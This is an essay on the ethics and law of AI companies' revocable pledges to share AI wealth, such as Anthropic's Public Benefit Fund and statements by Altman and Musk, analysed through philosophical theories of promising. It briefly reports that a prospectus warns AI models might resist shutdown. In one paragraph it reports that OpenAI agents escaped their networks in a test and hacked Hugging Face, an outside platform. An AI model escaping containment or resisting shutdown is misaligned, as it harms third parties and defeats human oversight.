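# Unenforceable Promises of Future AI Benefits as a Justification for Present Risk

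## A present risk defended by a promised benefit

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that the technology could cause disasters, including human extinction, yet they continue to build it. Part of their defence is that they expect AI to bring new medicines, faster growth, and wealth on a scale that no earlier industry has produced. In 2026 some of them added plans to share that wealth with the public. The people who live with the risk mostly have no way to hold the companies to those plans. Whether such a plan can still help to justify the risk is a question of ethics and partly of law. The question is older than AI, since dam builders and mining companies have long offered future benefits to the people they put in danger.

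### Anthropic's prospectus

A recent example is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026. A company must file this form with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and the prospectus in it must list the risks to buyers. Among the unusual risks that CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* were that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that AI models might "resist shutdown". Anthropic also wrote that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing the danger, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In a September draft, the company had also written that its own development of advanced models "could further increase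 the risk that our models cause harm", according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

Anthropic's warning about extinction is probably more than a legal formality, whatever one thinks of its accuracy. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter pointed out to CBS News, but extinction is not usually among them. The Hindustan Times relays Reuters' remark that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their own product might cause it. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down to sound like a normal business. Anthropic also warns of risks in places where no securities law requires it. Its statement about donating to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards mentioned both "enormous" benefits and "considerable"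 risks, some of them from the models themselves.

Eight days before the filing, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders have said that they will give away 80% of their own stakes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The Los Angeles Times found that the company also could not assure investors that "the expected positive impact" of the wider good it hopes to do would come about. Anthropic thus gives no assurance that it can contain the harm or deliver the benefit. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI has sketched similar plans, and that both companies call the commitment imperative because AI may disrupt people's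 work and livelihoods.

That stated reason is narrower than the warning. Anthropic's example of what the fund might address was the labour market, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Lost jobs are a much smaller matter than extinction, and Anthropic did not, in the announcement as reported, offer the fund as compensation for the risk of extinction. The fund would also be too small for that purpose. Canelakes valued the fund's shares at about $74 billion on 23 November 2026, or roughly $9 for each of the world's eight billion people. The fund would grow with the share price, and the board may add to it, but anyone defending an extinction risk by its benefits must rely mostly on the bigger claim that advanced AI will leave people in general far better off. A developer that publicly says it will ensure that people share in those gains is also making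 a pledge, but a much vaguer one than a percentage of shares.

### Risk now, benefit later

The developers are already taking the risk by training and releasing powerful models, and some of the harm has reached outsiders. In July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their networks during a test and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform that was not a party to the test. This harm was small compared with the disasters in the prospectus, but a large disaster would also fall on people who had no part in the decision.

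Nobody can undo such a risk after it has been taken. If the disaster happens, money does not repair it, and after an extinction there is nobody left to compensate. If it does not happen, people have still been put in danger, just as someone who is shot at has been put in danger even if the bullet misses. A developer can avoid adding further risk by not training the next model, but this does not reverse the risk it has already imposed.

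People inside the industry have described the timing in similar terms. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives"; a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. These are two people's judgements, and nobody can measure those odds. Still, the comparison with a bet is apt in one respect, because people are exposed to the risk before anyone receives the promised benefit.

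The benefit, by contrast, comes later and depends on the company choosing to provide it at each step. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for the fund's payments, and further gifts of shares are at the board's discretion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charitable foundation, which in America must give away 5% of its assets a year. The fund need not give away anything, and Anthropic could take all the money back, said Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). The public elects none of Anthropic's directors. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of them, and Anthropic has given its founders 50.1% of the votes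 on most matters that go to shareholders.

There is a gap in law and consent as well as in time. People who bought Anthropic's shares received the warning because securities law entitles them to it, and they could have read it and declined to buy. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), an opinion piece in Direct Message News, argues that investors can buy the upside but nobody can pay to escape the downside. The buyers face the same risk as everybody else, but their shares also give them a legal claim on the gains.

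Societies usually make an imposed risk more tolerable by holding whoever creates it liable for the damage and expecting them to carry insurance. That approach looks doubtful for AI. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the entire insurance industry, might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. People who cannot count on compensation for harm have more reason to ask which of the promised benefits are guaranteed.

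The contrast between a present risk and a later benefit needs two qualifications. First, some benefits are arriving now. People use Claude and ChatGPT every day and presumably benefit from them, and Canelakes lists gifts already under way, such as a first $500,000 for a food bank, a winter shelter and other Bay Area causes. That is a very small fraction of what the company and its founders have pledged. Second, the worst of the risk may come from systems that nobody has built yet, so "present risk" means risk from work going on now, even where the harm would come years later.

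### The factory and the clinic

Suppose a chemical company runs a plant at the edge of a town. Each year the plant has a small chance of exploding and flattening the nearest streets. At a public meeting, the owner announces that the company will build the town a free clinic once the plant turns a good profit.

*The exposed* are the people who bear the risk, whether or not they agreed to it. In the town, they are everyone within range of the blast, including the plant's workers, who took the job knowing the danger, and the children in the nearest streets, who never agreed to the risk. If the risk is human extinction, the exposed are everyone alive, including the developers' own staff.

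A *pledge* is any public statement that the speaker, or the speaker's company, will share a benefit. The owner's statement at the meeting counts as a pledge whether it created an obligation, described a plan, or only expressed hope about the profits.

A pledge is *unenforceable* when the people who stand to benefit cannot use a court, regulator or other body to compel the promisor to keep it or to obtain a remedy. A sincere pledge can still be unenforceable. The owner may fully intend to build the clinic, and may build an excellent one, but if he does not, the townspeople can only complain, boycott and write to the newspaper.

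It also matters who can enforce the promise. Suppose the plant's shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the clinic but the residents could not. The residents still could not enforce the pledge themselves and would have to hope that the shareholders cared. Anthropic's legal form raises the same issue. As a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose), Anthropic has to weigh the best interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", which seems to include everyone exposed to the risk. But a duty to weigh people's interests does not by itself entitle them to any particular benefit or let them sue. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* states that, ordinarily, "the rights to elect, remove, and sue directors belong exclusively to the stockholders". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue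 humanity's benefit* reports that, according to outside experts, the company also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. With that kind of leeway, the plant's owner could decide what counted as a clinic, and residents would have little chance of winning even if they could sue.

A *secured entitlement* is a claim to a benefit that the giver cannot withdraw at will and that the holder, or someone bound to act for the holder, can enforce. The town would have one if the owner signed a contract with the council that set a date and a penalty, or if he gave the money to an independent trustee with a legal duty to build the clinic. Some cases fall in between, such as a contract that the owner may cancel on a year's notice. A secured entitlement can still go unfulfilled. If the plant goes bankrupt before it has set any money aside, the town will not get its clinic,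 even though the council's contract is valid.

### Three ways for the pledge to fail

That last possibility is one of three quite different ways in which the residents might end up with nothing.

**The benefit never arises.** The plant makes no profit, so there is no money to build a clinic. AI could fail to pay off in the same way. The Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that the technology has so far brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Wealth held in shares can also shrink. By Canelakes' figures, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, and a fund that holds only those shares loses value when they do.

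This failure has a less obvious version that occurs only with very large risks, in which the disaster also destroys the promised benefit. If the plant explodes, the profits are lost, and perhaps the site of the clinic too. thezvi jokes that Anthropic might kill everyone, but that its stock and bonds would then perform identically. A share in AI's gains would therefore pay out only if the catastrophe did not happen. It could reward survivors for having borne the risk, but no contract could make it compensate anyone for the disaster itself.

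**The benefit arises and the giver withholds it.** The plant prospers, but the owner may change his mind or sell to someone who made no promise. He may also never refuse but keep putting the clinic off until next year. Enforcement exists to prevent this failure, which is the one a revocable pledge is most vulnerable to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Delay can also happen without bad faith. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's employees can place their donated shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, so a gift can be legally complete years before a working charity receives any of it.

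**The benefit arises but goes to others.** The company builds the clinic, but in the capital, where the owner lives. Anthropic has left open who would benefit. In its announcement, quoted by the Hürriyet Daily News, it said it "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". On the same day, according to Marketplace, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, said he would give every child in the United States a SpaceX share, then worth about $150. Musk was not offering to compensate anyone for AI risk, but his plan illustrates the mismatch, since an AI catastrophe would also harm people outside the United States. Some of the people now exposed to the risk will also die before any payment, and the money will go to people born later.

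Whether this last outcome is a failure depends on what the pledge was for. A clinic in the capital might treat more patients than one in the town, so it could be the better choice as charity. But it is a poor answer to the residents who ask why *they* should live beside the plant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant has a 50% chance of making enough profit, that the owner has a 50% chance of keeping his word if it does, and that a clinic, if he builds one, has a 50% chance of being within a given resident's reach. Multiplying these gives the resident a one in eight chance of ever using the clinic. A contract with the council would make the owner more likely to keep his word and, if it named the site, would make the clinic more likely to be within reach, but it would not make the plant more likely to earn enough profit.

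There are three main views on how much such a pledge can help the owner justify the plant. The first is that the pledge counts at its expected value, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by the chance that it arrives. The second is that a pledge that is a genuine promise also adds moral weight beyond the value of the benefit it makes more likely. The third and most demanding is that only a secured entitlement counts, and that until the residents have that entitlement, the owner must justify the risk without counting the clinic.

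## Predictions, intentions and promises in what AI leaders say

A statement can carry the extra moral weight of a promise only if it is one, and most public talk about sharing the wealth from AI takes some other form. The owner of the chemical plant might make four kinds of statement at the town meeting. "In ten years this town will be rich" is a prediction. "We plan to build you a clinic" is a statement of intention. "The government should tax plants like ours and build clinics" is a policy proposal for somebody else to carry out. "We will build you a clinic, you have my word" is a promise. The owner could say all four in one speech, and a resident who was encouraged by it may not remember which was which.

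### What makes a statement a promise

In the 1950s the British philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to utterances by which people do things instead of describing them. As a rough test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* counts as a speech act anything a person can do by saying that they are doing it. A person can promise by saying "I promise", but can't convince an audience by saying "I convince you". Austin held that such an act works only if there is an accepted procedure and the right person carries it out correctly and completely, in the right circumstances. Otherwise the act misfires, as when a passer-by with no authority pronounces a couple married. Insincerity is a different kind of fault. Someone who promises without intending to keep the promise abuses the procedure but has still promised.

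Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* lists the rules for promising that Searle, an American philosopher, developed from Austin's idea. The speaker must refer to a future act of his own and intend to do it. The hearer must prefer that the speaker do it, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. Finally, the speaker's words must count as taking on an obligation to do it, which Searle regards as the whole point of a promise.

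Under these rules, a promise must be about the speaker's own act, so nobody can promise that the economy will grow or that Congress will pass a law, though anyone can promise to push for the law. The act must also be more or less within the speaker's control. The plant's owner can promise to build a clinic, but if he promises that everybody in town will be healthy, he can at most be promising to do his best.

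### What each speaker answers for

If the clinic never opens, the residents' grounds for complaint against the owner depend on which sentence he used. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) illustrates the differences with a man whose friend wants him to come on an anti-war march and needs to know whether to keep him a seat on the coach. The man has not made up his mind, but he predicts that he will come. He must not mislead his friend, he must have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and he must warn his friend if it is going to be wrong. He has no duty to march, so if Saturday's newspaper persuades him that the war is just, he need only warn his friend in time.

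If the man has decided to march and says so without promising, his duties are much the same. He must intend to march, and he must warn his friend if he changes his mind. If he promises, he owes it to his friend to march, and giving a warning no longer releases him.

A confident prediction is no closer to a promise than a hesitant one. Owens imagines a man and a woman invited to the same party, which she will enjoy only if he stays away. He assures her that he will miss it, because his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for 48 hours. This gives her better evidence of his absence than most people's intentions would, but if the doctor is wrong, he is free to go, though perhaps he should warn her. Similarly, a developer who is 99% sure that AI will make everyone rich needs better evidence for saying so than one who is 60% sure, but neither has promised it.

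Owens's comparison does not cover policy proposals. Someone who proposes a tax is presumably responsible for arguing honestly and not working against the tax in private. A plant owner who calls for a clinic tax at the town meeting and then pays lobbyists to stop it has misled the town, even though he never promised it anything. If he campaigns for the tax and the legislature votes it down, the residents should hold the legislature responsible.

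### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that AI would "create phenomenal wealth" and drive the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of privately held land and of large companies, which would pay in shares. He assumed that American companies and land, then worth about $80 trillion together, would double in value within a decade and lose 15% because of the tax. On those assumptions, each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year.

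Near the end of the essay, Altman wrote that "everyone will have enough money to be able to afford" everything necessary. This sounds like a promise when quoted alone, but in the preceding sentence he said that this future needs both technology to create the wealth and policy to distribute it. At the start of the essay, he warned that without new policy most people would end up worse off than they were. He also called the fund an idea "in the spirit of a conversation starter". Congress would have to create it, and OpenAI would have no part in it except perhaps as a taxpayer.

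Altman has since voiced support for a "Universal Basic Compute" plan, which would give people a share of computing power, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. This is closer to something he could promise, because OpenAI controls a lot of computing power and could give some of it away without a vote. But voicing support for the plan does not commit him to providing the computing power.

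Elon Musk's statements are bolder and commit him to even less. At Davos in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he said of AI and robotics that "this is really the path to abundance for all". On 17 April he posted on X that federal cheques for a "Universal HIGH INCOME" would be the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods much faster than the money supply grew, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reported. Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* points out that the post had no legislation or programme behind it. In Austin's terms, Musk could not have promised the cheques even if he had used the word "promise", because he has no authority to issue them.

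Other leaders have mostly offered predictions. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* describes as a comprehensive but speculative vision covering social and political as well as technical questions. The essay's subtitle is *How AI Could Transform the World for the Better*, and the "could" suggests that it describes a possibility. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke in 2025 of an era of "radical abundance" if everything goes well, but neither his phrase nor Amodei's subtitle commits their companies to paying anyone.

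The statement that comes closest to a promise is about OpenAI's priorities. In an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, Altman said that a nonprofit will govern OpenAI even after it goes public, and that "we are going to put the mission first". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also said the mission wins if it ever conflicts with returns, and that if the share price falls because of missed profit targets, "then it falls". This resembles a promise because it concerns what Altman's own company will do, which is within its control and which many hearers would want. It is less clear whether he was taking on an obligation. He was answering a question about whether a stock market listing would change the company's soul, and he described the statement as something OpenAI will remind investors of. It works as a warning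 to people buying shares and sounds like a reassurance to everyone else, who could not work out from it what they would receive, or when.

The table lists these statements alongside Anthropic's October announcement of its Public Benefit Fund, the only entry in which a company set aside resources of its own.

| Speaker and date | Words used | Who is to act | Who is to receive | Conditions | Kind of statement |
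|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | "This revolution will create phenomenal wealth" | Nobody in particular | Not stated | None for the wealth; new policy for sharing it | Prediction |
| Altman, March 2021 | "We could do something called the American Equity Fund" | US government, by taxing companies and land | US citizens over 18 | A new law; the full rate only after the economy grows by 50% | Policy proposal |
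| Amodei, October 2024 | "How AI Could Transform the World for the Better" | AI developers and society at large | The world | "Could" | Prediction |
| Musk, January 2026 | "this is really the path to abundance for all" | Makers of AI and robots | Everyone | None stated | Prediction |
| Musk, April 2026 | "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" | US government | Americans, it seems | None stated | Policy proposal |
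| Altman, October 2026 | "we are going to put the mission first" | OpenAI | Not stated | A conflict between mission and returns | Intention, perhaps a promise |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | "might explore" direct distributions | Anthropic | "specific populations", not named | The company's discretion | Tentative intention |

The boldest statements are usually about benefits that someone other than the speaker would have to provide. Musk offers "abundance for all" and a high income, but market forces would have to supply the abundance, and taxpayers or the central bank would have to supply the income. Companies are much more careful in their wording when they talk about their own money. Legal advice may explain this, but an honest speaker would do the same, since people should be careful about committing to things they can be asked to deliver.

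### Mottos and disclaimers

Some statements are hard to classify. In 2004 Google's founders included the motto "Don't be evil" in a letter to future shareholders in the company's prospectus. They said that a company that does good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long run, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Like a promise, the motto concerns conduct that Google controls, and most people would want Google to follow it. But the founders did not specify any act, so a disagreement about whether Google had broken its word would be a disagreement about what counts as evil.

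The same letter also stated that the founders intended to give a new foundation about 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form. A stated intention is formally weaker than a promise, but anyone can check whether the founders carried this one out. The motto is better understood as a standing policy. The company had to mean it when announcing it, and ought to tell people if it stops following it. Altman's "mission first" resembles the motto more than the stated intention to give 1%, although OpenAI's charter makes "mission" somewhat more specific than "evil".

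Disclaimers raise a different problem, because a company may reassure the public in an interview while warning investors in its prospectus that forward-looking statements are not guarantees of future performance. Such warnings are routine, and a 1995 US law protects companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, for example where the company labelled them as forecasts and attached meaningful warnings. The law does not cover initial public offerings, but courts may also give weight to good warnings there. As the previous section described, Anthropic went beyond the routine wording when it told investors in its prospectus that it could not assure them of the good it hopes to do.

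Owens helps answer whether a disclaimer to investors cancels what the public heard. A speaker can avoid promising by adding "but I'm not promising", and the hearer may still sensibly rely on what the speaker says he will do. The speaker cannot avoid the duties that come with a prediction in the same way. If he adds "but don't count on it", he has either weakened the prediction or said something puzzling.

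A disclaimer can stop a statement from being a promise, at least for people who hear both. It doesn't excuse a forecast that the speaker had no good reason to make, and it does little for someone who watched the interview but will never open a prospectus of several hundred pages. The legal wording is harmless, but it would be wrong to let the public go on believing something that the company's lawyers had warned investors not to believe. If a company believes the cautious version, it should give it to both audiences.

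### When people hear a promise anyway

Ordinary listeners do not apply Searle's rules. When rich and powerful people say that everyone will share in the gains from AI, listeners may reasonably take this as a promise, whatever the grammar. News reports can strengthen that impression. In a single sentence, Pollard and Grantham-Philips wrote that AI companies had "begun sketching plans" to share their wealth and called this "a commitment", which sounds like a promise even though sketching a plan shows only a weak intention.

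The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah would have taken this objection seriously because, as Owens reports, he held that a person promises whenever others can reasonably take his behavior to show that he intends to bind himself. Owens replies with the example of a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that an old girlfriend is standing in for his fiancée. Everyone present could reasonably think that he meant to marry the woman beside him, yet he surely has no duty to give up his fiancée.

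That example shows that a blameless mistake does not bind anyone. It shows less about careless speakers, and Owens says his verdict is especially obvious when the man has not been negligent. The head of a large AI company has a communications staff and knows millions of people will hear him. If he lets a foreseeable misunderstanding stand for years, Atiyah's view looks much more attractive.

Even on Atiyah's view, though, the hearer's interpretation must be reasonable, and most of the statements in the table can't reasonably be read as promises. Nobody could reasonably read Musk's April post as an offer of his own money, since it names the federal government as the payer. Altman's "mission first" can much more reasonably be read as a promise. Lewinsohn (2021) notes in *Limited Assurance* that people can promise just by saying "I will" in a suitable context, and that it is often uncertain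 whether someone has promised.

A speaker can also owe people something without having promised. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the duty to keep promises belongs to a family of duties about the expectations we raise in others. He set out four principles:

- **Principle M** forbids manipulation. In the wording that Lee, in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces, it applies when one person gets another to do something by leading them to expect a return that he has no intention of giving, and can foresee that they will lose significantly by it.
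- **Principle D** requires due care. A speaker must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what he will do, when he has good reason to believe that they would suffer significant loss by relying on them.
- **Principle L** is about preventing loss. If a speaker has raised such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, and has good reason to believe that someone will suffer significant loss if he does not follow through, he must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.
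- **Principle F**, for fidelity, requires performance. It applies when the speaker deliberately assures someone that he will do a thing, knows that they want that assurance, and both sides understand what is going on. He must then do it unless they release him or he has a special justification.

Only Principle F obliges the speaker to do what he led people to expect. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that under the other principles he may instead warn them or compensate them for their losses.

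Suppose the owner in the town says only that he plans to build a clinic, and the residents therefore drop their own fundraising for one. Two years later he changes his mind. He has not broken a promise and does not owe them a clinic, but under Principle L he should have told them as soon as he began to waver. If he kept quiet, he may owe them something for the two lost years. The same would hold if a charity turned down other donors because an AI company said it planned to fund that kind of work. Legislators could be in a similar position if they shelved a tax because they expected companies to share their gains voluntarily. If a company encouraged that expectation with no intention of sharing anything, it would violate Principle M. The statements above contain no evidence that any developer has done this.

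Musk's advice about retirement saving is a harder case. According to Fortune, he told podcast listeners in January not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" because "it won't matter". Suppose a woman of 45 stops saving because of this, and at 65 she still needs money to live on. Principles D and L do not quite fit her case, since they concern what the speaker will do, and Musk was predicting what the economy will do. He does not owe her a pension, but he does have the ordinary duties of someone who makes a prediction. He needed good grounds for such specific financial advice, and if he comes to doubt it, he should say so soon, while she still has time to save.

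A speaker can easily avoid being bound by Principle F. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, reports Scanlon's point that one need only add, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Anthropic's "might explore" does this, and so does the description of its founders' pledges as revocable. Since the qualification takes only a few words, a company that leaves it out of its public statements has little excuse if people take it at its word.

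Lewinsohn doubts that assuring someone you will do something is enough to create a duty to do it. He describes a high school student, Jacob, whose father fears his son will enlist in a war. Without promising anything, Jacob calms his father by listing his reasons for not enlisting, including his objections to the war, his shin splints and a new girlfriend who shares his pacifism. Then the relationship ends, the enemy kills a friend of his, and Jacob decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob meets the conditions of Principle F but doesn't owe it to his father to stay home, though he would if he had promised.

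This seems right, and AI companies often reassure people as Jacob did, by giving reasons. A developer might explain that it will share its gains because angry, jobless voters would be bad for business. If the voters turn out to be calm or powerless, that reason disappears, and the developer can keep its gains without breaking its word. But Jacob's case does not undermine Principle L. If his father had turned down a job abroad to be near him, Jacob should at least have told him about the change of plan before the job went to someone else.

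If a speaker's duty rests only on the expectations he raises, a speaker whom nobody believes has no such duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) discusses this problem through Scanlon's example of the "profligate pal", a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. On this view, he would have no duty to keep it, and a developer whom nobody believed would likewise owe nobody a warning. Owens seems to avoid this result, because he holds that a promise gives the hearer a right to require the act, whether or not the hearer expects it to happen. On his account, a plant owner who has let down three towns still owes a fourth the clinic he promised it.

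## Whether a pledge to humanity is owed to anyone

Suppose the plant's owner promises the residents the clinic outright. If he later drops it, they can tell him he has broken his word to them. If he had promised to build clinics "for humanity", he would still have given his word, but it would be much harder to say who could hold him to it. AI companies often name humanity as the beneficiary too, so even a pledge that is clearly a promise may not be a promise to anyone.

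### What the recipient of a promise can do

A duty is *directed* when one person owes it to another. Everyone has a duty not to harm anyone, but a promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, creates a duty only to those who received it. The recipient need not be the person who benefits. If the owner promises the town's retiring nurse that he will build a clinic for the town, the residents would benefit, but he made the promise to her. If he doesn't build it, he wrongs the nurse by breaking his promise, and the residents go without a clinic.

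The nurse can therefore demand that the owner build the clinic, while her neighbours can only urge him to. If he fails, she can complain on her own behalf. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* argues that the person who was owed the duty is the proper recipient of an apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. A neighbour may criticise the owner's conduct but cannot forgive him for what he did to the nurse. She can also release him from the duty before he breaks it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this position as "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over another person's will in one particular matter.

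### Why promises bind

Whether anyone holds such authority over an AI company depends partly on why promises bind at all, which philosophers still dispute.

One family of theories starts from the social practice of promising. David Hume thought that nobody could understand a promise without human conventions, and he compared the idea that words alone create a duty to the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation. In his view, people keep up the practice because it is useful to all of them, and they come to feel that breaking a promise is wrong. John Rawls argued from fairness that anyone who voluntarily takes advantage of a just institution must follow its rules. A person who breaks a promise is, on this account, free-riding on everyone who keeps their word.

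These theories suit a pledge to humanity in one way, because the duty does not come from any particular listener. A company that makes a promise to everyone gains trust that other people's honesty made possible, and in return it should do what it said. But the theories have trouble explaining whom the company wrongs if it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon objected that on this view a broken promise mainly harms the practice and everybody who relies on it, when it should mainly harm the person who received the promise. On this view, an AI company that broke a pledge to humanity would wrong people in the same way as if it had broken a promise to a landlord.

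*Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) argues that people who contribute to a cooperative practice have a claim to the benefits its rules specify, as well as a duty to contribute. If the rules of promising give the recipient a claim to performance, then the nurse has that claim. This does not settle who counts as the recipient when a company addresses everyone.

Hume also relied on self-interest, since people who break their word usually suffer for it. Liberman (2020) replies with the example of a traveller who cons the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back, and disappears. He has nothing to fear from them, but he should still pay. A company that had become rich and powerful enough to ignore public anger would be in the same position.

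Thomas Hobbes held that when two parties each promise to act later, and nobody has the power to compel them, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. By that rule, an unenforceable exchange of AI risk for later benefit would bind nobody. This can't be true of promises in general, since a builder too poor to sue a rich client is still owed his fee. Hobbes is more persuasive on the practical point that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. The people exposed to AI risk have already performed first, without being asked.

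Scanlon's theory rests on assurance. His Principle F, described in the previous section, applies only where each side knows what the other wants and intends. Two people in conversation can easily meet this condition, but a company can't meet it with eight billion strangers, most of whom have never heard of the pledge. Under Principle F, the company would owe performance at most to the people who followed the announcement and wanted the assurance, and it could not identify them all.

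Critics have also accused Scanlon of arguing in a circle. The recipient is supposed to trust the speaker because he is obliged to keep his promise, but on this theory he is obliged only because she trusts him. The difficulty seems worse for an unenforceable pledge, since the public cannot rely on a court and must base its trust on the company's record or its interest in a good name. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but objects that the theory implies some people cannot make binding promises when they clearly can. He proposes a modified version.

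For a third group of philosophers, promising is a way of handing over authority. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016), Owens says that a speaker promises by communicating the intention of "hereby undertaking an obligation". A company can do that in a press release, but somebody must also receive the authority. In Owens's standard example, you promise me a lift home, and I may then require you to drive me or release you from the promise. If a company promised a single benefit to all of humanity, eight billion people would have authority over the same act and could give the company conflicting orders.

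Joseph Raz, another defender of this approach, held that people have the power to bind themselves because it is valuable to them, helping them cooperate and shape their own lives. He added that institutions would need a somewhat different justification, and the speaker here is usually a company. Shiffrin bases the duty on the relationship between the two parties, arguing that people need the power to make binding promises to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. A developer has no such relationship with most of the people its models could harm. Strangers can make promises to each other, but Shiffrin's reason for valuing promises applies less directly to those promises.

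Margaret Gilbert's theory is the least favourable to a pledge to humanity. She treats a promise as a joint commitment, in which both parties together commit to a plan that one of them will carry out. Each must openly express readiness to be committed, and each must know that the other has done so. A one-sided announcement, however sincere, does not meet these conditions.

### The argument that nobody is owed anything

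These theories suggest an argument against treating a pledge to humanity as a directed obligation:

1. A promise creates a duty to a person or group only if they can accept it and can release the speaker from it.
2. Humanity as a whole can do neither.
3. So a pledge that a company makes to humanity on its own initiative creates no duty to humanity.

There is a sensible reason for the first premise. Promises "aren't impositions" (Sharadin 2017, *Two Problems for Accepting as Intending*), so the recipient may refuse. If the owner promises to name the clinic after a resident who despises him, she should be able to say no. Philosophers call receiving and accepting a promise *uptake*, and they disagree about how much of it a promise requires. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient must accept or at least not reject.

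On that weaker version, silence is enough. But silence is poor evidence that someone accepts a pledge if she has never heard of it. Somebody among eight billion people is also bound to refuse, and it would be strange if one refusal cancelled the pledge for everyone else.

A reward offered to the public shows that uptake can come after the promise is made. A woman puts up a poster promising $500 to whoever finds her dog. Nobody has accepted yet, and she doesn't know who the recipient will be. When a boy who saw the poster brings the dog back, she owes him $500, and if she refuses, she wrongs him, not the whole neighbourhood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hallie Liberto uses cases with absent or not yet specified recipients to argue that uptake has a "backward reach", meaning that the duty can begin before anybody accepts, provided that somebody can accept later.

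The poster also provides a way to identify the recipient, which many pledges to humanity lack. The pledge "We will pay $100 to every adult who applies" would provide one, because people would identify themselves by applying. "We will make sure that AI benefits all of humanity" does not specify how a person comes to be owed something, or what they would be owed.

Election promises test the second premise. George H. W. Bush told the Republican convention in 1988, "Read my lips: no new taxes." In 1990 he signed a bill that raised several taxes, and his opponents used the broken promise against him at the next election. If Bush made this promise to the American electorate, then many millions of people can receive a promise together. They seem to have accepted it by electing him, and they could perhaps have released him from it if most of them had come to want the taxes. Hanford (2019) disputes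 the comparison, arguing that campaign promises differ in kind from standard promises.

Even if Hanford is right, a group's size does not seem to prevent it from accepting a promise. An electorate can act collectively because it has a list of members, a voting day and a rule for counting votes. Humanity has no such procedure, and nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. The second premise is therefore true today, but it would become false if people set up an institution that could respond to promises on everyone's behalf.

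A promise to a child is a stronger challenge to the first premise. Suppose a father promises his three-year-old daughter that he will pay for her education. She doesn't understand the promise and can't rely on it, but most people would think he owes it to her to keep it. Ingrid Albrecht explains such cases by arguing that the parent can accept the promise for the child, much as he might accept a gift of money on her behalf. He can do this because he is already responsible for her. An AI company that accepted its own pledge on behalf of humanity would be making itself humanity's guardian without being asked.

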